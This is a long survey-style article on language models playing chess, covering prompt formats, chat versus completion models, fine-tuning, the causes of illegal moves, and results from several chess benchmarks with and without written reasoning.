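The effect of chess being a small share of the training data is hard to separate from the effect of having few games, since adding chess to a dataset increases both the number of games and their share of the total. A proper test would train several copies of a network on the same games while varying the amount of other text. Comparing finished models from different companies can't separate the two effects, because the companies' datasets differ in many other ways.

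### Damage from chat training

On the day gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct came out, Slatton blamed the earlier failures on chat training, particularly reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and further training makes the preferred kinds more likely.

However, RLHF alone can't explain the difference. Hackaday notes that OpenAI described gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the model that won, as an InstructGPT-type model, and InstructGPT was heavily fine-tuned with human feedback. Its success suggests that a model can go through this kind of training and still play chess well. Hackaday attributes the better result to instruction tuning, but the chat models that lost had that tuning too.

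Rauno reports that the gap between base and chat versions was much smaller in other model families than in OpenAI's. If chat training generally destroyed chess skill, the open base models should have played well, but they didn't. The gap may have been smaller because these base models had little skill to lose.

A commenter on the same post raised another possibility, that the prompt held the base models back. Dynomight gave them instructions instead of a game record to continue, so the comparison may have understated the gap. Repeating it with bare game records for the base models would help to settle this.

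Chat models had shown some chess ability before any of these comparisons. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* estimated ChatGPT's rating at about 1000, using a prompt that cast it as a grandmaster playing Black and gave it the record of the game before each move. The post likens this to blindfold chess and argues that 30 moves are more than enough to prove that ChatGPT had learned the rules. But the estimate applies only to roughly the first 30 moves. ChatGPT tended to start making illegal moves 20 to 30 moves into a game, so its rating for complete games would have been lower.

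ChatGPT also had a rating of 1402 on Chess.com after 19 games. With so few games, chance could have moved the rating about 160 points in either direction. The site's board does not accept illegal moves, so an illegal suggestion could lower the rating only if the person relaying the moves resigned over it or lost on time. Under FIDE's rules, a player's second illegal move normally loses the game. A model that starts suggesting illegal moves around move 25 would be rated much lower under that rule, even if its legal moves were just as good.

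### Getting GPT-4o to play

A week after the first article, Dynomight published a follow-up that tried to bring out whatever chess skill the chat models had. It focused on prompts for GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI chat model. Willison reports that GPT-4o ended up almost as good as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and that two changes helped most.

The first was to put three worked examples in the prompt, each with an input and the expected output containing a valid move. Three examples can show a model what kind of answer to give but are too few to teach it chess, so a large improvement suggests that the skill was already there. GPT-4o still gave its move at once, so this is the better evidence about immediate play.

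The second change was to have the model repeat all the moves of the game before adding its own, which Dynomight called "regurgitation". Each token the model copies takes another forward pass, so its answer is not strictly immediate, even though it writes no analysis or candidate moves. By move 30, this can add a couple of hundred passes before the model gives its own move.

Copying out the game so far before giving a new move could help a model in two ways. The new move then comes at the end of an unbroken game record, as moves do in the training data, so a chat model's answer begins to resemble a completion. The model also processes the game again with more information: when it copies White's fifth move, the whole game is already in its input, so the values it computes there can take the current position into account.

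Repeating the moves before answering may improve a chat model's play by making it behave like a completion model, or by giving it extra tokens to compute with, possibly including some lookahead. The improvement is consistent with both explanations. An experiment could test them by replacing the copied moves with the same amount of unrelated text, or by having the program insert the copy so that the model only has to add the last move. Inserting the copy would keep the extra computation, but the copy would no longer be the model's own writing.

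Dynomight also tried giving the model a list of the legal moves, and it played worse, which is surprising if its main problem was not knowing what the rules allowed. A plausible explanation is that the list makes the prompt look less like a game record and puts many bad moves in front of the model just before it answers. Researchers who include such a list in other benchmarks to help the model may unintentionally lower its score.

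Fine-tuning also improved the results, but only when the prompts left out the examples, according to Best of AI's summary, *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* (2024). According to the same summary, no method brought a chat model fully up to the level of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Willison found the fine-tuning results less convincing than those from better prompts.

Dynomight's final theory, which combines two of the original four explanations, is that OpenAI trains its base models on more or better chess games than the makers of open models do, and that chat training then makes the skill hard to reach. If this is right, OpenAI's recent base models would play excellent chess when given a game record to continue. Outsiders can't check this, because OpenAI gives the public access only to the chat versions. A few examples in the prompt were enough to improve GPT-4o's play, which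 fits the theory and is further evidence against a hidden engine.

### One block of moves or separate messages

In an earlier experiment, researchers used gpt-3.5-turbo to test how far fine-tuning can make up for a bad prompt. They were in the winter 2023–24 cohort of the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, which trains people for AI safety research. They took positions from random points in recorded games, no earlier than the third move, and asked the model for the next move at a temperature of 1.

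The models received the games in two formats. One put all the moves so far into a single message, and the other split the game into a conversation, with the opponent's moves as user messages and the model's as replies. Both formats contain the same moves in the same order, and a human player would barely notice the difference.

Before any fine-tuning, some small changes to the single-message prompt had large effects. Asking for play at a rating of 2000 made almost no difference, but repeating at the end that the model should give its move without commentary helped a lot. Adding three sample answers made the model play much worse, although Dynomight later found that examples improved GPT-4o's play. The three samples were moves without any game context, and one of them, "aRxd3#", isn't correct notation. Dynomight's examples showed complete inputs with valid answers.

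Even with its best prompt, the chat model made far more illegal moves than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did with the only prompt the team tried on it, a PGN record whose header listed the model's side as the winner. The last column below applies the formula for 40 independent moves to each rate.

| Model and prompt | Illegal moves | Chance of 40 legal moves in a row |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo, worst prompt that reliably produced moves | a little over 25% | about 1 in 100,000 |
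| gpt-3.5-turbo, best prompt | roughly 5% | 13% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as Black | about 0.25% | 90% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as White | about 0.1% | 96% |

The team also compared the quality of the legal moves, using Stockfish 16 to measure how much worse each move left the position than Stockfish's own choice would have. On this measure, they could not confidently distinguish the best chat prompts from the completion model. The measure excludes illegal moves, and so may leave out the positions the chat model handled worst. But the result suggests that when gpt-3.5-turbo had kept track of the board, it chose moves about as well as the completion model. Its failures in full games may be due more to losing track of the board than to poor judgement or a lack of lookahead.

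The team then fine-tuned gpt-3.5-turbo separately on each prompt. They sampled several moves for each position and trained the model on the best one. The fine-tuned single-message versions made illegal moves at similar rates, so training had removed most of the differences caused by wording. The versions trained on separate messages formed a second group with a clearly higher rate. None of the fine-tuned models made legal moves as reliably as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

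The two groups also chose different moves. The models trained on single messages often agreed with one another, which is expected if training had brought out the same underlying skill. The models trained on separate messages agreed with the single-message group less often than the original model did, before fine-tuning, when it received the game in a single message. The researchers concluded that training had not activated the same way of playing in both groups, so a fine-tuned model's score is not a reliable upper limit on what the model can do.

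Two commenters thought the post's first title claimed too much. One proposed limiting it to the failure of fine-tuning to bring out GPT-3.5's chess abilities, because the team might not have trained the model enough and GPT-3.5 could be a special case. If it had seen a huge amount of chess in one exact notation, other formats might hurt its play unusually badly. OpenAI's fine-tuning service may also adjust only a small add-on to the network, which would limit what any customer's training could achieve. The other commenter said that small changes in a fine-tuning set-up often have large effects, so one set of runs can't establish a general rule.

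A January 2024 post on X by willdepue supports the objection. A reader of dynomight's first article linked to the post and identified willdepue as an OpenAI employee. Dynomight took it to mean that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 in chat mode on 100 examples raises it to the level of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. If so, chat training had hidden the model's chess skill without erasing it, and the scholars might have closed the remaining gap with a better choice of examples or format. The reader suspected that OpenAI had trained the completion model on such examples, but the post is weak evidence about that model's training because it appeared four months after the model's release.

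## Illegal moves by chat models

Chat models lose many games by proposing moves that the rules forbid. A model may track the pieces incorrectly, or it may track them correctly and misapply a rule, for example by moving a pinned piece, ignoring a check or castling through an attacked square. It can also choose a legal move but write it in a form that the program can't read. Such format problems accounted for most of the unplayable outputs in Acher's 2023 games with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

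### Telling the causes apart

Sometimes an illegal move shows what caused it. If a model moves a knight from f3 when f3 is empty, its representation of the position is wrong. Most cases are less clear. If a model moves a pinned bishop, it may have misplaced the rook that pins it, or it may have the rook on the right square but fail to apply the rule against exposing the king. Illegal castling is even harder to explain, because the right to castle depends on whether the king and rook have moved before, which the current placement of the pieces doesn't show.

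*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) sorts the illegal moves of networks trained on chess into error types and attributes only two of them clearly to a wrong internal picture of the board. According to the paper, others, including jumping over a piece and castling illegally, could come from a wrong picture of the board, a poor grasp of the rules or a wrong memory of the game.

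*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) uses a similar classification. A piece that moves in a way its type never can, such as a rook moving diagonally, suggests that the model has lost track of which piece is on the square. A move along a blocked path could come from an error in tracking the pieces or in applying the rules. The remaining class is moves that leave the player's own king in check, and king moves were especially prone to this error. Better tracking of the pieces did not reliably reduce the other kinds of error, so the causes seem to be at least partly separate.

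Changing the prompt alone can alter how often a model gives a legal move. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) asked two small base models without a reasoning mode for the best move in checkmate puzzles. OpenLLaMA gave a legal move in 5.5% of positions and RedPajama in 19.3%. Tang then told the models how many moves it would take to force mate, which has no effect on what is legal. OpenLLaMA's rate rose to 20.0%, while RedPajama's fell to 3.1%. Much of the difference therefore probably came from how the models handled the prompt. Tang's measure also counts a reply with no readable move as a failure, so it can't separate format errors from other failures.

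Tang also gave the models ten tries at each position, and RedPajama found a legal move in 50.8% of positions. Ten independent tries, each with a 19.3% chance of success, would have been enough in about 88% of positions, so the model must have kept failing on the same positions. When Tang told it why each move had failed, it found a legal move in 95.3% of positions.

A model can also be better at reading a board than at following a series of moves, so a single legality score can mislead. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026), which checks chess commentary written by language models, counts misplaced pieces separately from sequences of moves that could not be played. *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026) makes the same distinction for models given extra training. Training on commentary substantially reduced misreadings of the board, but one version,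 also trained on boards drawn in text characters, produced more illegal sequences than the original model. Both papers tested written commentary rather than immediate answers.

### Board reading in ChessQA

Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025), in *ChessQA*, set models 3,500 chess questions, of which 1,100 concern the rules and the state of the board. The questions split the work of finding a legal move into parts:

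| Task | What the model receives | What a wrong answer may mean |
|---|---|---|
| List every piece and its square | FEN | Misread board |
| Name the pieces giving check | FEN | Misread board or misapplied rule |
| List the legal moves of one piece, or of all pieces | FEN | Misread board or misapplied rule |
| Write the FEN after 1–5, 6–10 or 11–15 plies | FEN and moves | Misread board or failure to update it |

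Only fully correct answers get credit. A model scores zero if it finds 34 of 35 legal moves, or if it places every piece correctly after 15 plies but miscounts the moves since the last capture.

None of the answers were immediate, because every prompt included an instruction to analyse step by step. Even with its thinking mode off, GPT-5 wrote an average of 1,236 tokens per problem. With thinking on, it answered 97% of the questions on rules and board state correctly, so a 2025 model could do these tasks almost perfectly when it could write at length before answering.

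To measure how much misreading the board mattered, Wen and colleagues added a list of the pieces to the prompts. Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy across the benchmark rose from 14.5% to 23.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 24.1% to 31.0%, apparently with thinking off for both. The improvement shows that misreading caused some of the errors, but it wasn't the main problem, since both models still got more than two-thirds of the questions wrong with the list.

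One of GPT-5's mistakes, made with thinking on, came from misreading a FEN line. One row read "p2bp1Np", which puts a white knight on the g-file, after one empty square, but GPT-5 placed it on the f-file. It then looked for a skewer, an attack on a valuable piece with a lesser one behind it, and reported that Black's queen attacked the knight with a pawn behind it. This would have been correct if the knight had been on the f-file.

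In another problem, GPT-5 started with the pieces in the right places but failed to update their positions as it considered moves. It rejected the best move, knight to f6, because it expected White's queen on h4 to capture on d8 a few plies later, but the knight on f6 would have blocked the queen's path. GPT-5's final answer was a legal move, so a count of illegal moves would not include this error.

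The FEN format may cause many of the illegal moves that chat models make when they answer immediately, because reading it requires counting along each row, an odd task for a text predictor. *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024), a benchmark from the search company Kagi, gave models 1,000 positions in FEN and asked for only a move. GPT-4 answered illegally in 18.3% of them, GPT-4o in 12.7% and Claude 3 Opus in 46.4%. In Acher's games, where GPT-4 received the moves played so far, only about 0.6% of its moves were ordinary illegal ones. Puzzles are harder than typical positions, and the versions of GPT-4 may have differed, but the gap is about thirtyfold. Although FEN spares a model from tracking the position move by move, it may be harder for some models to use than the game record.

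Models can also fail to notice that a position is illegal. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) asked models to check positions and refuse to evaluate illegal ones. Many of the illegal positions had castling rights or an en passant square that did not fit the pieces, and a few had no king. The models rejected between 44.2% and 96.0% of the illegal positions, though it is unknown whether reasoning was enabled. These rates mean little without knowing how often each model wrongly rejected legal positions, since a model that rejected every position would score 100%.

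### ChessBench and the list of legal moves

ChessBench, a benchmark by the machine learning engineer Benjamin Brumfield, combines two measures of legality into a score called coherence:

$$C = m \times g$$

*m* is the share of individual moves that are legal, and *g* is the share of games with no illegal move. The figures below are second-hand, from *ChessBench* (2026), a summary written by the language model Claude Sonnet 5 and published on a York University website. *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026) reports that Claude at first disputed the view that chess exposes a basic failure of language models, then adopted it after repeated pressure. The summary's interpretation therefore deserves less weight than its numbers.

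Neither *m* nor *g* can exceed 1, so a coherence of 0.915 means that at most 8.5% of games contained an illegal move. The last column estimates how often illegal moves occurred, assuming that games last 40 moves and errors are independent.

| Model (reasoning setting unknown) | Coherence | Games with an illegal move, at most | About one illegal move in |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.915 | 8.5% | 460 |
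| GPT-5.5 | 0.890 | 11.0% | 350 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.810 | 19.0% | 200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.764 | 23.6% | 150 |
| o3 | 0.716 | 28.4% | 120 |

The summary's rankings don't fit well with its claim that illegal moves explain the models' weak play. GPT-5.4 is the most coherent model but only the fourth strongest, with a rating of 1029. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is the strongest, at 1149, although its games could contain illegal moves more than twice as often as GPT-5.4's.

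The summary reports that Claude Opus made legal moves 73% of the time when the prompt listed them and 8% of the time when it didn't. Neither the version of Opus nor its reasoning setting is known. The summary calls this the decisive test of its claim that models lack an adequate internal board, but it also says later that Opus may instead have failed to work out which moves were legal.

The test can't separate those two explanations or rule out a format error. A list of legal moves shows the model both what the rules allow and the exact notation the program accepts. A model that had been writing good moves in the wrong notation would improve from seeing the notation alone.

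The 8% figure looks suspicious. chessbenchllm lists four versions of Opus, from 4 to 4.6, with thinking off, and between 90% and 95% of their moves were legal at the first attempt. The gap is more likely to come from differences in the prompt or required format between the two websites than from differences in how well the models understand chess.

Even with the list of legal moves, 27% of the moves chosen were illegal. Copying any entry would have been enough, so these failures can't be due to ignorance of the rules. Kolasani and colleagues also found that models given the list sometimes chose illegal moves, and Dynomight found that such a list made GPT-4o play worse. A better experiment would compare three prompts, one with a sample of the notation, one with a list of the pieces and one with the legal moves. If the sample alone removed most of the errors, those errors came from trouble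 with the notation rather than from losing track of the board.

### Legality in late 2026

The chessbenchllm table of November 2026 is more useful here because it gives the thinking setting for most models.

| Model | Thinking | Games | Legal at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | medium | 13 | 99.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | high | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | high | 11 | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | low | 47 | 98.0% |
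| GPT-5.2 | off | 68 | 97.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | off | 20 | 93.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | off | 30 | 90.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | off | 3 | 77.3% |

Reasoning models now rarely propose illegal moves. With thinking off, GPT-5.5 still proposes one about every 14 moves, and at that rate only about 6% of 40-move games would have no illegal moves. The table has no results with thinking off for GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2, so it doesn't show whether the newest models have improved at playing without thinking.

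chessbenchllm prompts models for only a move, but the costs suggest that some write analysis first, even with thinking off. A game by GPT-5.2 with thinking off costs 89 cents on average, compared with 2 cents for GPT-5 with thinking off and $1.34 for GPT-5.2 on its high setting. Longer games and higher prices could explain part of the 44-fold difference between the two models with thinking off, but probably not all of it. GPT-5.2's 97.5% may therefore be partly due to written reasoning.

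The chessbenchllm prompt gives the current position at every turn, but some chat models still fail almost immediately. In the site's game records for 2 December 2025, Llama 3.3 70B forfeited three games within two moves, and gpt-3.5-turbo forfeited two games as White on its first move. Neither model has a thinking mode. Moving a pawn from the starting position requires little tracking of the game, so the most likely cause is a format error or a basic failure to use the prompt.

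### Four moves that defeat GPT-5

Much stronger models can also make illegal moves in short games. In *GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking as Other LLMs in Chess*, Acher reports using a simple four-move sequence to make both versions of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, play an illegal move. Acher had earlier found illegal moves by GPT-3.5, GPT-4, DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and o3. GPT-5 Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and o3 are reasoning models, so they reasoned before making these errors. The reasoning setting for plain GPT-5 is unknown.

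A single failure disproves any claim that a model always plays legally. This one came after only four moves, so an error doesn't require a long game. One example can't show how often the model fails, and Acher, who was looking for a sequence that would cause trouble, acknowledges that this one is very specific.

In ordinary games, by contrast, the chessbenchllm table shows that GPT-5 at medium thinking made only legal moves in 22 games, and o3's moves were legal 99.2% of the time. With thinking off, GPT-5's rate was 91.2% over 54 games. A model can thus be very reliable in the positions it usually meets and still make illegal moves in unusual ones that a determined opponent can find. To measure how widespread these failures are, a researcher would need to test the model several times on each of many unusual openings, chosen before seeing its answers.

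### What a legal move requires

A player who always makes legal moves must know where the pieces are, how each one moves, and whether a move would leave the king open to capture. Checking the king's safety by trying out the move, as Shannon's program did, is a very short form of lookahead. A model that never did this would still make legal moves in most positions, because most moves don't endanger the king. A high legal-move rate over whole games is therefore weak evidence of even one ply of lookahead.

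Positions with checks and pins are more informative. When a king is in check, most otherwise legal moves are illegal, and a model that still plays a natural developing move is probably completing a familiar pattern. Many of GPT-4's illegal moves in Acher's games were king moves, which is consistent with either a weakness in checking the king's safety or losing track of the enemy pieces.

A network could avoid many of these errors without looking ahead, by learning which squares the opponent attacks and keeping the king off them. This fails when the king retreats along the line of a check. Suppose a white rook on e1 checks a black king on e7. The king blocks the rook's path to e8, so that square seems safe, but the rook attacks it once the king steps back. A player must picture the board after the move to see this, or know the pattern as a special case. A model that reliably avoided such retreats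 would be doing a little more than reading the current board, though it could have learned the exception from the many games in which players never retreat this way.

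## Chess with written reasoning forbidden and allowed

A direct test of what written reasoning adds to a model's chess is to give the model the same positions with and without permission to write out its reasoning. If it plays much worse without the text, its network can't do all of that reasoning internally. If it plays equally well, the text adds nothing, either because the network finds the move anyway or because the written analysis is poor. Few studies make this comparison cleanly. Most compare a reasoning model with a different model labeled "non-reasoning", which may still write several paragraphs before it moves.

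### Four modes of play

Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *ChessArena*, come close to a clean comparison. On their platform, language models play one another in four modes:

| Mode | What the model receives | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Bullet | The position in FEN | Forbidden; the program rejects any answer that contains it |
| Blitz | The position in FEN | Optional; for models without a thinking mode |
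| Standard | The position in FEN | Expected; for reasoning models |
| Blindfold | The moves so far, as a conversation | Allowed |

Bullet and Blitz differ only in whether the model may write out its reasoning, so a model's results in the two modes form a paired test, though an imperfect one. Some models may answer immediately in Blitz too, since reasoning is optional there. The Bullet prompt also seems to keep the Blitz instructions to analyse the position thoroughly, and then requires the model to output only a move.

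Liu and colleagues gave the models the same 1,000 positions in every mode, once with a list of the legal moves and once without. They measured the legal-move rate and the top-move rate, the share of positions where the model chose one of Stockfish's three highest-rated moves. Picking legal moves at random gives a top-move rate of 14.8%, while Maia-1100, a network trained to play like a human of modest strength, reaches 78.3%.

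| Model | Mode | Legal, with list | Top, with list | Legal, no list | Top, no list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Bullet | 98.7% | 25.0% | 74.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | Blitz | 97.5% | 25.9% | 71.6% | 29.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Blindfold | 96.8% | 20.1% | 72.7% | 20.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Bullet | 98.6% | 22.5% | 75.2% | 17.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Blitz | 99.6% | 26.1% | 68.4% | 18.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Blindfold | 98.2% | 23.9% | 77.3% | 18.9% |
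| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Bullet | 80.6% | 16.1% | 56.3% | 12.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Blitz | 93.4% | 26.7% | 63.7% | 16.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Blindfold | 96.5% | 26.0% | 66.0% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | Bullet | 95.9% | 17.8% | 69.1% | 15.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | Blitz | 89.8% | 24.9% | 64.2% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Blindfold | 96.1% | 19.9% | 75.3% | 17.2% |
| o3 | Standard | 99.6% | 58.7% | 98.0% | 62.0% |
| o3 | Blindfold | 98.4% | 46.9% | 86.9% | 43.5% |

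Allowing GPT-4.1 to reason made no measurable difference. Its top-move rate was less than a point higher in Blitz than in Bullet, and with 1,000 positions, chance can easily produce a gap of two or three points. With the list, Qwen3-235B gained 7 points from reasoning and DeepSeek-V3.1 gained almost 11. Claude gained just under 4, which is borderline distinguishable from chance. Without the list, DeepSeek-V3.1 gained about 4 points and the others about 1 or less.

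GPT-4.1's written analysis was probably too poor to help, rather than unnecessary because its network already did the same work. Its moves were weak in both modes, closer to random choice than to Maia-1100, so there was little hidden calculation to find. The reasoning model o3 found a top move more than twice as often, but Liu and colleagues have no Bullet result for it, so this test doesn't show how well o3 would have done by answering at once.

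The Blindfold mode also requires the model to track the game through a long series of messages. GPT-4.1 often avoided this by moving the same piece it had moved on its previous turn. When Liu and colleagues asked for the full FEN line after such a conversation, even reasoning models did poorly, with DeepSeek-R1 getting 5 of 100 positions right and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking getting 1. The test is strict, because a FEN line with every piece in place is still wrong if the move number is off.

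### Rejected outputs and weak moves

A low top-move rate can come from bad legal moves or from answers that weren't legal moves. Dividing the top-move rate by the legal-move rate gives the share of legal moves that were top moves. With the list, this share was 20% in Bullet and 29% in Blitz for DeepSeek-V3.1, and 19% and 28% for Qwen3-235B. Most of the loss in Bullet therefore came from choosing worse legal moves.

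Forbidding reasoning didn't generally lead to more illegal moves. Without the list, three of the four models made legal moves slightly more often in Bullet than in Blitz. A model that writes out its analysis may sometimes lose track of the real position, for example by looking several moves ahead and then answering with a move that is legal only in the imagined position.

GPT-4.1 found top moves more often without the list, although about a quarter of its moves were then illegal. In a separate test with 1,008 puzzles, where it was free to reason, it solved 15.9% without the list and 7.2% with it. Dynomight had found that the list similarly hurt GPT-4o. The list helped Claude, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B on the 1,000 positions, so a benchmark that always includes one will favour some models over others.

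In full games, Liu and colleagues allowed five retries after a failed answer and counted a further failure as a forfeit. They rated the players with Glicko, a relative of Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. All the Bullet players had the list of legal moves, so the table compares them with other players that had it:

| Model | Bullet | Blitz | Blindfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1583 | 1686 | 1699 |
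| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1452 | 1654 | 1625 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1382 | 1553 | 1437 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1369 | 1483 | not rated |

All four models rated 103 to 202 points lower in Bullet than in Blitz. Only Claude's drop is clearly larger than chance would produce, but it is unlikely that all four dropped by chance. Taking away the list also lowered ratings. GPT-4.1 fell to 1623 in Blitz and DeepSeek-V3 to 1482.

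The random mover has a rating of 1524, above three of the four Bullet players, so these ratings are less impressive than they look. Maia-1100 is rated 2220 here, about 600 points above the Lichess rating of about 1600 that Liu and colleagues give it. On this inflated scale, GPT-4.1's 1583 indicates much weaker play than the 1750 that Acher estimated for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

The random mover's rating comes mostly from opponents failing to answer. Of its 91 wins, 87 were by forfeit. Forfeits don't explain the weak Bullet results of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, however, since all 15 of their combined Bullet losses were by checkmate.

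The Bullet players produced many answers that the program couldn't read. Format errors occurred in 13.5% of GPT-4.1's attempts and 25.3% of Claude's, while illegal moves occurred in only 1.4% and 0.6%. Few attempts included written reasoning, which was forbidden; DeepSeek-V3 had the highest rate, at 3.4%. Retries usually fixed these errors, so the ratings mainly reflect the moves. Claude drew 28 of its 34 Bullet games and won none, but it won 13 of 74 in Blitz.

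Top-move rates within the games show the same pattern but are harder to interpret. Claude's rate was 34.6% in Bullet and 52.0% in Blitz, but the random mover's was 40.3%, far above the 14.8% that random choice gives on the fixed positions. When one side is completely winning, many moves probably tie for best, and games between weak players contain many such positions. The 1,000 fixed positions therefore allow a fairer comparison of the modes.

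### LLM Chess and the random opponent

Kolasani and colleagues tested far more models but never forbade reasoning. In LLM Chess, every turn starts a new conversation, and the opening message contains neither the position nor the earlier moves. The model must reply with one of three commands, which show it the board, list its legal moves, or make a move. It loses if it gives three invalid replies at one step or goes ten exchanges without moving.

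Each model played Black in 30 games against an opponent that picked legal moves at random. A game counted as a draw if it reached 100 moves by each side. The average results were:

| Result | Non-reasoning models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Won by checkmate | 0.7% | 45.4% |
| Drawn | 24.6% | 30.2% |
| Lost by checkmate | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Lost through an instruction failure | 71.9% | 24.4% |

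Most of the non-reasoning models' losses came from instruction failures and had little to do with chess strategy. Across 76 models, Kolasani and colleagues counted about 123 unusable commands and 75 illegal moves per 1,000 moves. The 71.9% figure also seems to include models that never completed a game. There were 35 of these, including a few reasoning models. Based on their individual results, the 29 non-reasoning models that did complete games lost about 41% of their games to instruction failures, and they still almost never won.

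"Non-reasoning" here means only that the model had no separate space for thinking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote an average of 263 tokens per move with its thinking mode off, DeepSeek-V3's March 2025 version wrote 411, and Qwen Plus wrote 440. That is enough for a few paragraphs of analysis. At the other extreme, seven models averaged between six and nine tokens, roughly the length of the command and the move, so they had no room to reason. The percentages that Kolasani and colleagues report for these models, some of which played more than 30 games, correspond to the following counts:

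| Model | Tokens per move | Games | Won | Drawn | Lost by checkmate | Instruction failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Max | 6.1 | 60 | 0 | 58 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.1 | 30 | 0 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4 32K | 6.7 | 33 | 0 | 32 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 7.7 | 59 | 1 | 50 | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.0 | 44 | 0 | 41 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 8.2 | 84 | 0 | 51 | 8 | 25 |
| GPT-4 | 8.2 | 33 | 0 | 30 | 3 | 0 |

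Together these models won one of 343 games. An opponent with no plan checkmated them 27 times. All but two of the 290 draws came from reaching the move limit.

Drawing with a random mover is a bad result, because the random mover soon gives its pieces away, leaving a competent opponent far ahead with only checkmate to deliver. Confirming a mate in one requires seeing that every possible reply still leaves the king under attack, which takes a short lookahead or a familiar mating pattern. When no mate is available yet, the player has to drive the king towards the edge of the board over several moves. These models had 100 moves to do this. By contrast, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct won nearly every game it finished against Acher's random mover.

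Some of the models may have been too weak to reach winning positions. GPT-4.1 Mini chose Stockfish's best move on 4.1% of its turns, compared with about 3% expected from choosing randomly among 35 moves. It blundered on 31% of its turns. Engine scores for the final positions of the drawn games would help determine whether the models rarely reached winning positions or reached them and failed to checkmate.

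The study also includes something close to a paired test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With thinking off, the model won 2 of 42 games, lost 5 by checkmate and lost 5 through instruction failures. With thinking on, it wrote 671 tokens per move, won 9 of 37 games and lost none. The result suggests that more reasoning helped, but it isn't a comparison with immediate play.

### The missing game record

Kolasani and colleagues left out the earlier moves partly because a chess engine can choose a move from the position alone. Omitting them may hide the skill of a language model that plays well only when continuing a PGN record. In LLM Chess, the model instead receives a board made of Unicode chess symbols and must answer in coordinates such as "e7e5".

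When Kolasani and colleagues added the earlier moves to the prompt, the blunder rate fell from 11.2% to 1.6% of moves for o4-mini and from 9.1% to 3.5% for Grok 3 Mini, each on its low reasoning setting. This doesn't settle the question about PGN, because the added moves were also in coordinates and both models reasoned before answering.

A small experiment by Liu and colleagues bears on the notation itself. They gave GPT-4.1 positions in Blitz mode without the list of legal moves and varied the history that came with the FEN line:

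| History in the prompt | Legal moves | Top moves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 28.4% |
| List of moves in coordinates | 70.2% | 26.2% |
| PGN | 75.4% | 34.5% |

The coordinate list made little difference, while the PGN record improved both measures by 6 or 7 points. Liu and colleagues think PGN is closer to what the model saw in training. The PGN record may also have been more complete, since their usual coordinate list covers only the last ten moves. GPT-4.1 could reason in this test too, so the effect on immediate answers may be larger or smaller.

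The commands in LLM Chess were another obstacle. Kolasani and colleagues put the board and the legal moves directly in the prompt, leaving the move command as the only one of three. The reasoning model o4-mini's score against the random mover then rose from 73.3% to 96.7%, counting draws as half a point. A weak result in LLM Chess may therefore partly reflect trouble with the commands.

The LLM Chess ratings also can't be compared with the 2023 estimates for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Kolasani and colleagues calculated ratings only for strong reasoning models, the best of which, o3 on its low setting, reached 758 against the Dragon engine. Acher used a different engine, Stockfish, and a PGN prompt. The random mover is rated about −122 on the Dragon scale and 1524 on ChessArena's.

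The results for o3 don't fit the Dragon scale very well either. A player rated 758 who always plays Black should score about 94% against the engine's weakest setting and 46% against its fifth. In roughly 33 games at each setting, o3 scored 82% and 72%. The engine's settings may be closer in strength than their official ratings indicate, as Karvonen found with Stockfish under short time limits.

### Newer models with reasoning on

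More recent studies mostly let models reason, so their results serve as a benchmark for play without reasoning. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives models both the FEN line and the full PGN record, but no list of legal moves. A model that proposes an illegal move gets three retries without being told what was wrong. Eleven models each played 40 games against every other model, using their providers' default settings.

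| Model | Rating |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1297 |
| o3 | 1009 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 |
| Grok 4 | 773 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 632 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 |

The scale sets the weakest model at zero. The ranking reflects both chess skill and how much each model reasons by default, which can vary widely between providers.

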